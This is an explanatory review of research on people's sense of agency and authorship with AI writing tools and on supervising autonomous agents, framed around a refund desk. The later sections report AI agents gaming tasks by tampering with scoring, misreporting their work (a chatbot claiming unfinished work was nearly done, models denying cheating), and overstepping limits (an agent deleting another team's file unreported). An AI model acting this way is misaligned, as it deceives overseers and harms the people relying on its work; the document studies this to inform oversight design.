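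In another version of the test, participants watch a clock hand and report where it was when they acted or when the tone sounded. This shows whether the action seemed later or the tone earlier, but it takes longer and poorly suits participants who are also watching a simulated aircraft. Both versions measure the sense of agency indirectly, since attention or effort might also change how long a delay seems.

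### Four levels of autopilot

Berberian, Sarrazin and colleagues (2012), in *Automation Technology and Sense of Control*, used binding to study automation. They had 13 people from the French aerospace laboratory ONERA, none of them expert at flying, supervise a simulated aircraft. Whenever another aircraft appeared on the flight path, the system circled it in red and the aircraft had to change its heading. The autopilot had four settings:

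- The participant chose a new heading, set it with a scroll wheel and pressed a button to engage it.
- The system chose the heading, and the participant set and engaged it.
- The system chose and set the heading, and the participant only pressed the button.
- The system did everything while the participant watched.

A message 0.75 to 2.25 seconds later announced whether the aircraft had avoided the conflict. Participants estimated this delay and, after nine trials with each setting, rated from 0 to 3 how strongly they felt they had caused the manoeuvre. With each increase in automation, their delay estimates got longer, which indicates weaker binding, and their ratings fell.

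In the first three settings, the participant finished by pressing the same button, so the difference between the settings must come from what the participant had done beforehand. Choosing the heading and setting it both seem to have added to the feeling of causing the result. If this carries over to the refund desk, clicking "send" will feel different when the worker has written the letter than when the assistant has drafted it.

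The sample was small, and because the fully automatic setting involved no button press, participants had to time the delay from a green light. Automation had no clear effect on estimates of the shortest delay. Berberian and colleagues report that binding and ratings were closely related, with an average correlation of −0.84 between estimated delay and rated agency. But they calculated this within each person across the four settings, and any two measures that change steadily with automation would correlate strongly, so it doesn't show that people with stronger binding also give higher ratings.

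The fall in ratings has since appeared in a larger sample. Chen and Zhang (2025), in *The Impact of Automation on Risk-Taking*, had 43 students inflate balloons on a screen. Each pump earned a little money, but a balloon that burst earned nothing. The computer did the pumping, and students could stop it whenever they liked. The conditions differed only in how the pumping started, and after each balloon students rated how far they had felt in control of the inflation:

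| How the pumping started | Average rating, 1 to 7 |
|---|---|
| Any key, at any time | 5.1 |
| A key the computer named, at any time | 4.6 |
| A key the computer named, within two seconds | 4.1 |
| By itself | 3.8 |

The students' earnings depended on when they stopped pumping, and they had the same control over that in every condition. Their sense of control still fell by more than a point because they had less say in how the pumping began.

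### Telling a computer what to do

In two online experiments, Didion and colleagues studied a very simple version of giving an agent an instruction.

In the first, 36 people pressed a key, which caused a beep. A synthetic voice then said "up", "down", "left" or "right", and a square moved in that direction. On each trial, participants estimated one of the three delays. They showed binding between their key press and the beep, but not between the beep and the voice. The delay between the voice and the movement seemed longer to them than it was.

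The second experiment, with 50 people, removed the beep and turned the task into a game. The square became a ghost that won or lost points depending on which way it went. In the specific condition, participants pressed the left or right arrow and the computer followed the instruction. In the general condition, they pressed the space bar and the computer picked a direction at random. There was binding between the key press and the computer's voice (p = 0.006), but none between the voice and the ghost's movement in either condition.

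Participants who had chosen the direction mostly said that they had caused the movement, while those who had pressed the space bar mostly said that they hadn't, even when the ghost won points. Only the arrow keys determined where the ghost went, so participants' judgements of agency matched their actual control in this experiment, unlike their feelings of agency.

Didion and colleagues conclude that people judge that they caused an outcome when their command is specific and the outcome is meaningful. The evidence that specificity matters is good. But participants made these judgements only in the game, where the outcome was meaningful, so the study can't show that they would have judged a meaningless outcome differently.

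The claim that people had no feeling of agency over the final outcome also needs caution. Participants estimated only the delay between the computer's voice and the movement, never the whole delay from their own key press to the movement. Before testing for binding, the researchers used a regression to remove the effect of the delay's length from the estimation errors. The remaining errors average zero across all trials, so if they average below zero for one delay, they must average above zero for the other. The researchers report a similar pattern in the raw errors, but the safer conclusion is that binding was weaker for the movement than for the voice.

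In an earlier experiment, Pfister and colleagues found much the same when the follower was a person. Someone who gave a command showed binding with the follower's action but not with its outcome.

A worker who tells the refund agent to "refund this customer in full" has given a specific command, and would probably say afterwards that they had refunded the customer. A worker who tells it to "deal with today's messages" is closer to someone pressing the space bar. Didion and colleagues suggest that designers who want people to take responsibility for the result should have the system make them pause and reflect, because their immediate sense of agency won't prompt them to.

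### Reliable automation and the sense of control

Researchers disagree about whether people feel more or less in control when automation works well. *The reliability of assistance systems modulates the sense of control* (Vantrepotte, Chambon and Berberian, 2023) found that they feel less in control. Participants had to avoid a cloud of moving dots by pressing the left or right arrow key, and a sound followed each key press. On some trials they chose the arrow themselves, and on others a system chose it and they had to press it. The system had three versions, which made different numbers of mistakes.

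The 34 people in the analysis showed the strongest binding with the least reliable system, underestimating the delay by 159 milliseconds, compared with 127 milliseconds for the most reliable one. This difference appeared only when the system displayed a confidence level for each answer. Vantrepotte and colleagues think that people put more effort into the task when they could see that the system's confidence was low, and that this effort strengthened their sense of agency.

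Chen and Zhang found the opposite in another balloon experiment, with 51 students. A warning sometimes flashed when a balloon was about halfway to bursting. Students rated their control at 3.9 when the warning appeared for 80% of balloons, 3.7 when it appeared for 50% and 3.5 when it appeared for 20%.

Chen and Zhang suggest that the results differ because their system failed by missing dangers, whereas the system in the dot experiment gave false alarms. This doesn't fit the dot experiment very well, because picking the wrong arrow is neither a missed danger nor a false alarm. A simpler explanation is that a more reliable balloon warning gave students more actual control over their earnings, because it helped them decide when to stop, and their ratings may just have reflected this. In the dot experiment, a more reliable choice of arrow gave people less to do.

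The two experiments also used different measures, since one used ratings and the other only binding. Binding may reflect more than the sense of agency. When the system didn't display its confidence, binding was stronger on trials where the system had chosen the arrow than on those where people had chosen it themselves. This result is hard to explain if binding measures only how far people feel they caused the sound, and it contradicts what one would expect from the autopilot experiment.

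Two other experiments that Vantrepotte and colleagues describe suggest that people also take credit for success. In an experiment by Wen and colleagues, participants steered a pointer while a computer ignored their wrong commands. They had less control than without the computer but felt they had more, presumably because the pointer went where they wanted. Ueda and colleagues found that this kind of help raised the sense of agency until the machine did more than 90% of the work. Beyond that, the sense of agency fell even though performance kept improving, and the researchers think this was because people could no longer credit themselves with the result.

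Workers may credit themselves with corrections that autocorrect made. A worker who types "refudn" and sees "refund" might feel like a good typist, whereas one whose agent has closed forty cases overnight knows the agent did the work.

### Suggested sentences, paragraphs and whole replies

Writing, unlike steering, produces a finished text, which the writer may or may not regard as their own. *Comparing Sentence-Level Suggestions to Message-Level Suggestions in AI-Mediated Communication* (Fu, Newman and colleagues, 2023) reports the experiment closest to the refund desk. In it, 120 people acted as a politician's staff and answered three emails from members of the public. A third worked without help, a third could call up suggested sentences, and a third could get a full draft. Another 1,000 people then rated how helpful and reasonable the replies were.

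| | No help | Suggested sentences | Full draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time for three replies | 16.4 minutes | 15.8 minutes | 8.5 minutes |
| Share of the final text from the AI | none | 51% | 76% |
| Readers' rating, 0 to 1 | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.69 |

People given full drafts were faster, more satisfied and wrote the replies that readers liked best. But people given suggested sentences agreed more strongly with the statement "I wrote the emails". This seems fair, since they had planned the replies themselves and supplied half of the words. Those given drafts mostly edited, and in 26% of cases they sent the draft unchanged.

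People who worked from the AI's drafts may still have contributed more than they thought. Readers rated unedited drafts 0.62 on average and the replies people produced from such drafts 0.69, so the editing seems to have helped.

The suggested sentences were at a disadvantage because the AI often cut them short and wrote them without seeing the whole email. Reading and choosing between them also took nearly four minutes, which cancelled out most of the time they saved. *Content-Driven Local Response* (2025) proposes a compromise for email on phones, in which the writer first builds a reply using suggested sentences and can then have the AI improve the whole message.

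*Shaping Human-AI Collaboration* (Dhillon, Molaei and colleagues, 2024) compared smaller differences in automation and measured ownership directly. The 131 participants each wrote three short argumentative essays: one without help, one with suggestions for the next sentence and one with suggestions for the next paragraph. They pressed Tab to get five suggestions and could pick one or reject them all.

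Suggested paragraphs raised quality by 0.18 points on a seven-point scale and increased writing speed by roughly a fifth. Suggested sentences lowered quality by 0.29 points and had no clear effect on speed. Dhillon and colleagues suspect that people lost their train of thought as they switched between writing and judging isolated sentences. The paragraphs raised quality most for people who didn't write regularly (0.53 points) and had no clear effect on the quality of professional writers' essays.

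Writers' sense of ownership, rated on a 20-point scale, fell by 3.7 points with suggested sentences and 5.7 points with suggested paragraphs, which the researchers call a moderate decrease. Satisfaction with the essay fell by about two points with either kind of suggestion, even though the essays written with paragraph suggestions were better. Writers may value a text partly for the work they put into it. The wording of the question could also have lowered ownership ratings slightly, because it began by reminding people that they had collaborated with an AI.

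Dhillon and colleagues used GPT-3 DaVinci, and Fu and colleagues used another version of GPT-3, a model from 2020. Their results on quality and speed are out of date, because a current model would write much better sentences and paragraphs. There is no reason to expect that its sentences would still make an essay worse. The loss of ownership may well have lasted, because it doesn't depend on the suggestions being bad, and better paragraphs would, if anything, leave the writer with less to change.

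### Signing a text that an AI wrote

In *The AI Ghostwriter Effect*, Draxler, Werner and colleagues (2023) found that most people who don't feel that a text is theirs still don't say so when they publish it. They had 30 people each produce four postcards from an imaginary trip to New York and post them on a website, filling in the author's name themselves. Participants wrote one postcard themselves. For another, they could change up to 30 words of a text by GPT-3. For a third, they chose between three GPT-3 texts, and for the fourth they simply received one.

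Afterwards, participants rated who had been in control and who should own the text, on a scale from themselves to the AI. They felt most in control when writing, less when editing, and least when choosing or receiving a text. Choosing from three texts made no clear difference compared with receiving one.

Ownership instead dropped sharply as soon as the AI had written the text, and didn't differ clearly between editing, choosing and receiving. With 30 participants, the experiment could have missed a modest difference, and people who felt more in control did tend to claim more ownership. The result is also compatible with the steady decline that Dhillon and colleagues found, because their participants wrote the essays themselves and added AI passages of different lengths, while all three kinds of AI postcard started from a complete text by the AI.

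For each kind of AI postcard, only six or seven of the 30 people mentioned the AI as an author. Most of the others put their own name to a text they had said should belong to the AI. When asked about this, 17 thought disclosing AI help should not be compulsory. Some said the AI was only a tool for saying what the writer wanted to say, or that reading the text before sending it was enough. Others feared that friends would take offence if they found out.

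Signing someone else's words isn't specific to AI, since people have long signed texts by human ghostwriters. Draxler and colleagues compared AI with a supposed human ghostwriter in a second experiment with 96 people. Participants attributed ownership to the human more readily than to the AI, and the mismatch between ownership and the name on the postcard was larger for the human. The stakes were low, however, because the text was a postcard on a website.

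At the refund desk, a worker's signature on a standard letter shows the customer whom to ask about it, even though the letter also carries the shop's name and nobody expects the worker to feel like its author. A worker who signs a letter they have barely read may be unable to explain why it refuses a refund.

### Detailed prompts and limited access

A writer can contribute a lot to a text without composing its sentences. *NIRVANA* (2026), which presents a dataset on how students use AI for essays, cites research by Joshi and Vogel in which longer, more detailed prompts helped writers keep a sense of ownership. This resembles the arrow-key result, since a detailed prompt also settles in advance more of what the machine will do.

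Another approach is to limit the AI's help. *Effects of Varying LLM Access on Essay Writing Behavior* (Christenson, de Langis and colleagues, 2026) reports a pilot in which 24 students wrote a short essay on whether students should choose courses for interest or for jobs. Eight had no AI. Another eight could send up to three prompts to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and got short, general advice, while the remaining eight could use it without limits.

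Five of the eight students with limited AI access said they would submit the essay as their own work, compared with two of the eight with unlimited access. The other six with unlimited access were unsure. Average marks were between 88% and 89% in all three groups. Students with unlimited access spent the most time on their essays (30 minutes), and those without AI spent the least (23 minutes).

Christenson and colleagues suggest that limiting AI use may preserve students' confidence in their authorship better than unlimited use, while keeping some of the benefits, but their pilot is much too small to establish this. Three students account for the whole difference, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large, in either direction, about 30% of the time.

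The limited group also received a different kind of help, because the researchers told its chatbot to give general guidance and encourage students to develop their own ideas. Even a larger experiment with this design couldn't show whether the number of prompts or the type of answer made the difference. A student who is unsure about submitting an essay may also be thinking of the university's rules rather than whether the essay feels like theirs.

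### Daily users who feel more capable

All of this suggests that people feel less involved as an assistant does more, at least once it does most of the work. Yet many daily chatbot users say they feel more able to shape their lives. Beacock, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency*, studied 51 daily users in the United States, Germany and Singapore in 2025. Participants kept video diaries, and the researchers interviewed them for about two hours at home or at work. Google funded the study and employs several of its authors.

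Most participants linked AI to a greater ability to get things done, think clearly, handle their emotions or deal with other people. A man in the United States fixed a door after photographing a part he couldn't name. A father in Singapore learned enough about autism to judge whether his son's clinicians were competent. A German flight attendant in her forties overcame a gap in her skills and became a DJ.

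Errors did not put these people off. One business owner asked a chatbot for a presentation to investors, and it repeatedly said the work was nearly finished. It failed ten hours before the meeting, and she had to make the presentation herself. She kept using it because she felt it had helped her in much more important ways, including leaving a religious cult. A medical student whose chatbot gave an invented figure in its investment advice said, "It isn't supposed to be reliable." Beacock and colleagues argue that theories of trust, which predict that people will use a machine less after it fails, can't explain this behaviour.

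That argument is weaker than it sounds because the researchers recruited people who used a chatbot every day, which excluded anyone who had stopped because of errors. The study shows that some people keep using chatbots despite serious errors, but not how common this is.

People whose lives were unpredictable, with little money or few friends to rely on, used AI for more sensitive matters and reported the largest gains in agency. People with settled lives tended to describe it as a useful tool for work, and a few reported none. Some users with little confidence in their own judgement ended up feeling worse. One American woman spent so long revising emails with ChatGPT that she blamed herself for wasting time, and she believed whatever it wrote was better than anything she could write.

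These interviews are consistent with the experiments on writing because the experiments concerned ownership of a single text, while the daily users were talking about what they could get done over weeks and months. A support worker could say that none of today's letters are really theirs, but that they can now answer customers in German. *Exploring the Effects of Generative AI Assistance on Writing Self-Efficacy* (2026) describes an earlier study of students with a similar split. Those who used AI writing platforms gained more confidence and organisational skill than those who used ordinary storytelling software, but their sense of creative identity did not increase significantly.

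The flight attendant and the participants in the experiments also had different alternatives to using AI. The participants could all have written the essay or postcard themselves, so every sentence from the AI replaced one of their own. The flight attendant might not have made any music without AI, so she may have been comparing her music with no music at all.

Daily users also set their own goals. In the ghost game, people judged that they had caused the movement because they had chosen its direction, although the computer carried it out. Someone who decides to leave a job and has a chatbot write the resignation letter has likewise made a specific choice with a result they care about. They might take full credit for resigning but none for the letter's wording. This is a guess, since choosing whether a ghost moves left or right is very different from resigning, but researchers could test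 it by asking the same people about both the decision and the text.

Beacock and colleagues acknowledge that people can feel capable without being so. They did not test what their participants could do, with or without AI, and they note that some of the gains may be illusory or may come at the expense of later abilities. The programmers who learned a new library with an AI assistant scored lower on a quiz without it, and a worker who needs the assistant to write to customers in German can't do so when it goes offline. Some of the daily users worried about this themselves. One American who was pleased with how much AI had improved his data analysis caught himself wanting to ask a chatbot to do a simple sum.

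## Supervising an assistant that acts on its own

Supervising an agent means following what it does, judging whether that is right, and stepping in when it isn't. A worker at the refund desk may have full formal power to do this, with buttons to approve each refund and stop the agent, and a log of all its actions. But that power is of little use if the worker doesn't know the refund rules, can't follow the log, or has eight seconds for each case.

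*Regulating AI Agents* (2026) sets a demanding standard for meaningful oversight, requiring that people can monitor agents in real time and override them where necessary. Agents often work too fast and on too large a scale for that, and an off-switch doesn't help once an agent has done something irreversible. Close supervision is also expensive, and it removes part of the benefit of having an agent that works alone.

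### Before, during and after the work

A worker can check the agent's plan before it starts, when no harm has been done. Reading "Look up the order, apply the 30-day rule, refuse the refund, write to the customer" takes a few seconds. The worker can catch a misunderstood request or a wrong rule, but not a mistake the agent makes later, such as opening another customer's order. If the plan is only to "check whether a refund is due", the worker can't tell which rule the agent will apply.

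If the agent needs approval for each action, the worker can stop a payment just before it is sent. But the requests interrupt the worker's other tasks, and the agent has to wait for an answer. Each request also shows only one step, so the worker may approve five reasonable steps that together lead to a wrong refusal.

Checking the final result interrupts the worker least. It comes too late if the assistant has already sent a letter or made a payment, but it suits work that is easy to undo, such as most code. Even in code, people miss many errors. In *Looks Fine to Me*, participants fixed only 28 of the 71 hidden errors in the agent's code, although the researchers had warned them that the required tests covered only basic functions. For 34 of the 43 errors they left in, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5.

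### Editing plans and approving steps

In *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025), 248 people used an agent for six simulated everyday tasks, such as setting alarms and paying a credit card bill. The agent wrote a plan and then turned each step into an action. Some participants could edit the plan, some could correct each action, and some could do both. The rest had to accept whatever the agent did.

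Three of the agent's plans were correct and three were flawed. Participants said whether they trusted each plan to produce the right outcome, and He and colleagues counted this trust as calibrated if people trusted a correct plan or distrusted a flawed one. Between 75% and 97% of each group had calibrated trust for the correct plans, compared with 3% to 27% for the flawed ones. The average over all six tasks was 50%, which is what someone would score by trusting every plan without reading it. Being able to edit the plans did not improve participants' calibration.

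The measure is sometimes too harsh. In the credit card task, the agent working alone succeeded 78% of the time despite its flawed plan, so people who trusted that plan were usually right about the outcome. The currency task is better evidence because its plan put two transactions into one step, and the agent, which could take only one action per step, always left one out. Yet at least 80% of the people in each group that couldn't edit this plan trusted it.

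The table gives the share of participants who ended up with a correct result in three of the tasks and overall.

| Task | Agent alone | User corrects actions | User edits plan | User does both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange currency twice (flawed plan) | 0% | 0% | 10% | 13% |
| Change weekday alarms (correct plan) | 95% | 89% | 75% | 82% |
| Book a trip to Japan (correct plan) | 6% | 23% | 3% | 22% |
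| Average of all six tasks | 54% | 53% | 47% | 56% |

Editing the plan helped a little when it was flawed and did harm when it was correct. Correcting the agent's actions helped with the trip, because the agent tended to pick an itinerary that didn't match the request, and this error wasn't visible in the plan. The overall averages did not differ significantly. People who edited plans reported more mental demand, time pressure and frustration.

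The agent ran on GPT-3.5, and a current model would make far fewer of these mistakes. Plan editing wouldn't necessarily become more useful, because users would have fewer errors to fix and would more often risk introducing errors into plans that were already correct.

### A hiring test for data scientists

Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, studied 20 professionals supervising an agent on a much harder job than a short, flawed plan for exchanging currency. The participants were designers, product managers, software engineers and data scientists at one large technology company. They thought aloud as they worked for 30 minutes on a test that a company had used to hire data scientists.

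The task was to build a model that predicts which employees will leave. The data did not record who had left, which was stated in the instructions, so participants had to construct a substitute. When the researchers gave the agent the whole task at once, it built this substitute from the same figures it then used to make predictions. A shop would make the same mistake if it had no record of complaints, counted anyone who wrote more than three messages as a complainer, and then used the number of messages to predict who complained. The predictions would match the shop's definition almost perfectly but would be useless for identifying customers who had actually complained.

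Of the 15 participants who got as far as a trained model, 11 had this error in their work, and none of them noticed it. Four of the 11 were experts, based on their self-reported data-science skills and experience.

Participants who left more decisions to the agent finished more of the task (a correlation of 0.59) but understood the result less well (−0.73). The seven with the best understanding completed 30% of the required work on average, compared with 76% for the others. Two designers handed in complete work but could not explain how their model had been built. The programmers who used both Copilot and an agent faced a milder version of this trade-off.

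Ma and colleagues also state that people who delegated more were more likely to produce invalid solutions, but their evidence is weak. Participants with better understanding scored 62% for the validity of their work and the rest scored 51%, which is not a significant difference. The scoring may also have favoured people who worked slowly, because someone who never trained a model couldn't make the circular error, and the graders left items that didn't apply out of the score.

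Experts more often broke the task up and questioned the agent's output. All four participants who challenged the agent's method during review were experts. But three of the eight experts showed no understanding of their own solution. One had divided the task among three subagents (helper agents that the main agent starts) and ran out of time before reading their output.

Novices tended to overestimate their involvement. Seven of the 12 left more to the agent than they had said they usually would, and none left less. Some asked the agent to check its own work instead. One had agents criticise each other's work, and another asked the agent whether the result met all the requirements. Both handed in complete work that still contained the circular error.

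The time limit probably made the trade-off worse, since job applicants had several days for the same test. With another hour, the careful participants might have finished and the fast ones might have checked their work. But people at work may also be short of time because they have other tasks to do.

### An email sent without a preview

Users can also object to an agent's actions even when it makes no mistake. In *Assistant or Actor?*, 20 computer science students, all largely new to agents, did five tasks with OpenClaw, a general-purpose agent that can run commands, write files and send messages. One task was to write to a professor, and the agent sent the email without showing it to the student first.

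On a scale from 1 to 5, students' trust in the agent averaged 3.10 for this task and between 3.80 and 3.95 for the others. Their wish for the agent to ask before acting averaged 4.65, compared with 2.85 or less for the other tasks. All 20 students named the lack of a preview or confirmation as the riskiest part. The researchers call this reaction "delegation regret", meaning users are unhappy that the agent did something they would not have authorised, even if it did it well.

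The email results don't fully separate regret about unauthorised action from regret about errors. Students rated the email task the least successful, at 3.70 compared with at least 4.30 for the others, so some of the regret may have been about the text. Whether the agent lacked authority is also debatable, because the task was to draft and send an email. One student admitted having told it to send the message but thought it should have waited for a review, so the student had authorised an email but not that particular one. A support worker who tells an agent to refund a customer might similarly want to check the amount first.

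The scheduling task gives clearer evidence that unannounced actions bother people. Eight students were surprised that the agent had saved a file on the computer without mentioning it, although they generally found the schedule useful.

The researchers think people withdraw trust more when an action is irreversible and visible to others than when the stakes are high. Students were least concerned about approval (2.40) when the agent checked which version of an assignment to submit, the task with the highest stakes. But in that task the agent only gave advice and the student still had to submit the file, so the comparison may just show that people worry less when an agent advises than when it acts.

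### What users do with permission requests

These students wanted more requests for approval, but people who use agents every day get a great many. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asks by default before it runs a command or changes a file. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, users accept 93% of these requests and over time stop paying close attention to them, which the company calls approval fatigue.

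Careful users would also approve nearly every request if nearly every request were harmless, so the 93% approval rate doesn't prove fatigue. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, report figures from OpenAI's internal use of its coding agent, Codex. Of 10,000 actions, 720 would have needed a person's approval. A second AI reviewed those 720 instead and rejected seven. This reviewer misses some dangerous actions, but if its decisions were roughly right, a fully attentive person would have approved about 99% of the requests. A reliance drill with planted bad requests would make it possible to distinguish attentive users from tired ones.

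Judging 720 requests at ten seconds each would take two hours, or about 17 minutes for each bad action stopped. Whether that is a good use of time depends on the harm prevented, which could be anything from a misnamed file to the loss of a company's database. Anthropic's incident log includes some serious cases, such as an agent that misread an instruction and deleted branches (separate lines of work on the code) from a remote server.

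People also find ways around requests for approval, so asking more often can leave an agent with less supervision. Trębacz and colleagues report that some users switch to a mode with no restrictions and others approve commands they don't understand. A sizable minority of people inside OpenAI had allowed every command that begins with "python", which lets the agent run almost any program it writes.

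Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) shows how supervision changes with experience. New users of Claude Code let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and by their 750th session this had risen to over 40%. But experienced users interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. (A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.) Anthropic concludes that people move from approving every action to watching the agent and stepping in when needed.

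This is a sensible way to supervise, and the rise in interruptions is some evidence that users are not simply fatigued. The most common reason for interrupting was to correct the agent or give it missing technical information (32%). But people who approve each action can refuse one instead of interrupting, so interruptions would rise somewhat after they switched off approvals, even if they paid no more attention than before. Experienced users may also set longer jobs, which leave more time for an interruption in each turn. The Decoder concluded from the same data that experienced users "don't intervene much more often".

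People who reach 750 sessions may also have differed from the others from the start. More importantly, the data don't show whether users interrupted at the right moments or how many harmful actions they let through. Both readings could be true of the same person, who might watch closely in the morning and hardly at all late in the day.

Anthropic also estimates that only 0.8% of the actions that agents take through its programming interface are irreversible. If so, it makes sense to skip most approvals, as long as the agent still asks before doing anything irreversible. This works less well at the refund desk, because Anthropic gives emailing a customer as an example of an irreversible action.

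### How often agents cheat

Selective monitoring depends on problems being visible, and an agent that cheats may hide them. The security company Gray Swan measures cheating in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated to complete an ordinary task, averaged over 25 scenarios. In this measure, an agent cheats if it takes a shortcut that makes the task look done, for instance by tampering with the scoring, or if it crosses a boundary it should have respected. A refund agent would be cheating if it marked a case "resolved" without paying the customer, in order to raise the shop's count of resolved cases.

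Cheating rates differ widely between models. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) lists 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Google's newer Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs. Faisal's *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. The agent deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting this.

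Gray Swan designed the scenarios to measure cheating, so rates at a support desk are likely to differ. Still, a supervisor's job depends heavily on how often the agent cheats. If it cheats in half of its runs, the supervisor will soon notice. At a rate of 0.8%, a supervisor could quite possibly read a hundred reports without seeing a case, which makes it hard to stay alert. The rates also exclude unintentional errors, such as applying the wrong refund rule.

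Asking an agent whether it cheated is a weak check. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reports that the UK's AI Security Institute caught all five models it tested cheating on cybersecurity tasks, and that most did not report it when asked. A supervisor who suspects cheating needs the record of what the agent did rather than the agent's own summary.

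### Whether supervising agents makes people worse at it

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that all this will get worse, because supervising agents erodes the abilities that supervision requires. They put it in four words: "oversight degrades the overseer". Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Developers can't foresee everything an agent might do, and people who read only its output miss errors. Somebody therefore has to supervise it as it works.
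2. Doing this well takes attention, knowledge of the task and critical judgement.
3. Extended use of AI weakens all of these.
4. People who supervise agents therefore become less able to do so.
5. If developers train agents on users' approvals, the agents will learn to produce whatever inattentive people approve, which makes supervision harder still.

Checking the output isn't enough, as the circular models show, but that doesn't mean a person must watch the agent in real time. For example, if an agent can only prepare refunds for later payment, a worker has until the end of the day to check them.

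There is good evidence that supervisors need to know the task. In *Looks Fine to Me*, beginner Python programmers fixed 17% of the hidden errors, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%. In the hiring test, the only two people who recognised or avoided the circular error were data scientists. Skill isn't enough, though, since even the advanced programmers left 43% of the errors unfixed.

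The argument depends mostly on the third premise, which combines two claims. The first is that people's attention fades while they supervise. In *Looks Fine to Me*, participants caught 12 of 24 hidden errors when the agent had visibly failed on the previous task, but only one of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. These numbers are small, but they suggest that seeing the agent fail keeps people alert only briefly. A rest or another visible failure might restore their attention, so this lapse is not yet a loss of ability.

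The other claim is that people lose skills they once had, which would be much harder to reverse. For this, Mitchell and colleagues rely on research into AI use in general, including the brain recordings of essay writers, which are weak evidence of lasting harm. The programmers who learned less about a new library with AI help failed to gain a skill rather than losing one they already had. None of these studies measured how well people supervised an agent before and after a year of doing it.

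Such a study would be worth doing because people now use these tools heavily, with Claude Code users averaging 20 hours a week according to Anthropic. The nearest evidence so far comes from *Looks Fine to Me*, in which participants with more experience of agents were neither better nor worse at fixing hidden errors. If supervising agents quickly damaged people's judgement, the experienced participants should have done worse. However, the study had only 36 participants, who rated their own experience, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect.

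Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns pages for the user to judge, whereas an agent asks the user to authorise actions in a plan that is already under way. The same result also shows no sign of adaptation yet, since experience with agents didn't help participants find errors.

Mitchell and colleagues consider better explanations and logs necessary but not sufficient, because people need attention and judgement to use them and explanations can increase misplaced trust. The experiment in which written explanations led people to accept more wrong answers supports the second point. Mitchell and colleagues also say that nobody has demonstrated agents trained well enough to make supervision unnecessary. A cheating rate of 0.8% is progress towards such agents, but a shop that buys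 a different model may get one that cheats in most runs.

The feedback loop in the last step is the most speculative part, and Mitchell and colleagues call it "potential". They cite evidence that people prefer and trust models that flatter them, but no case of an agent that became harder to supervise because its developers had trained it on careless approvals. The mechanism is still plausible, because if users accept 93% of requests whether or not they have read them, developers can learn very little from an approval about whether the action was right. Mitchell and colleagues therefore want developers to check approvals against a separate measure of how well people are supervising, such as how many planted errors they catch.

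## Choosing how much to automate

If people supervise agents poorly, a designer can give the agent less to do or ask less of the supervisor. Designers have four main options:

- Analysis only: the assistant gathers and analyses the information, and the person makes the choice.
- Parts to assemble: the assistant supplies short pieces, such as summaries or suggested phrases, and the person puts the work together.
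- Adaptive automation: the degree of automation changes with the task, the stakes or the user.
- Full automation with selective checks: the assistant does the whole job, and a person examines some of the results.

### Analysis without the choice

The case for automating only the analysis is based on the boundary Wickens and colleagues proposed between informing people and choosing for them. People who still make the decision have to think about the facts, so they may notice one that looks odd, and they stay in practice.

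Having the assistant gather the facts and leave the decision to a person works best when gathering them is most of the work and the person, once informed, decides better than the assistant. It helps much less with forty simple refunds, because a worker still has to make forty obvious decisions.

Analysis doesn't always help people decide. In *From Text to Trust* (2025), people predicted incomes and criminal reoffending with the help of an AI model. Adding an analysis written by a language model did not significantly change their accuracy, over-reliance or under-reliance. However, participants also had the AI model's prediction, and an analysis might help more without one.

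### What science journalists want to keep

Some professional writers draw a similar line for themselves. Nishal, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Helping Me Versus Doing It for Me*, interviewed 20 science journalists about writing pitches, the short proposals that freelancers send to persuade editors to commission a story. The journalists tried mock-ups of four AI tools:

- an open-ended chat assistant
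- a tool with set tasks, such as reworking the opening or suggesting people to interview
- a critic that flags problems of accuracy, clarity and bias in what the journalist has written
- a tool that finds magazines looking for stories and drafts a whole pitch from the journalist's past work.

The journalists welcomed help finding magazines, earlier coverage, data and interviewees, as long as they decided what to use. They also welcomed criticism of their drafts. Most did not want AI to supply the central idea or the text. Half of the journalists ranked the critic first. Another five preferred the drafting tool, but for finding information rather than for its drafts.

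One journalist compared a robot that measures out the ingredients with one that cooks the meal, and added, "I like cooking." Journalists also had practical reasons to write their own drafts and pitches. Many worked out what a story was about by writing the first draft, and editors use pitches to judge whether a writer can deliver. Another journalist thought that checking an AI's pitch against the scientific study would be harder than reading the study and writing the pitch.

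Journalists differed in what they wanted to automate. One enjoyed the puzzle of finding the right magazine and didn't want to give it up. Some would accept an AI draft for a dull story based on a press release, or when they were exhausted. Several early-career journalists were especially drawn to quick drafts, although they probably have the most to learn from writing their own.

These are opinions about mock-ups, and people may choose differently with a real tool and a deadline. In the experiment with politicians' emails, people given full drafts were more satisfied than people given sentences. But they were answering someone else's mail, while a journalist pitches their own idea under their own name.

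### Making people decide first

The critic comments only after the journalist has written something. Designers can impose a similar order on any task with cognitive forcing, which interrupts quick acceptance and makes people think before they go on. Medicine already used such methods, including checklists, pauses during diagnosis and asking a doctor to rule out an alternative.

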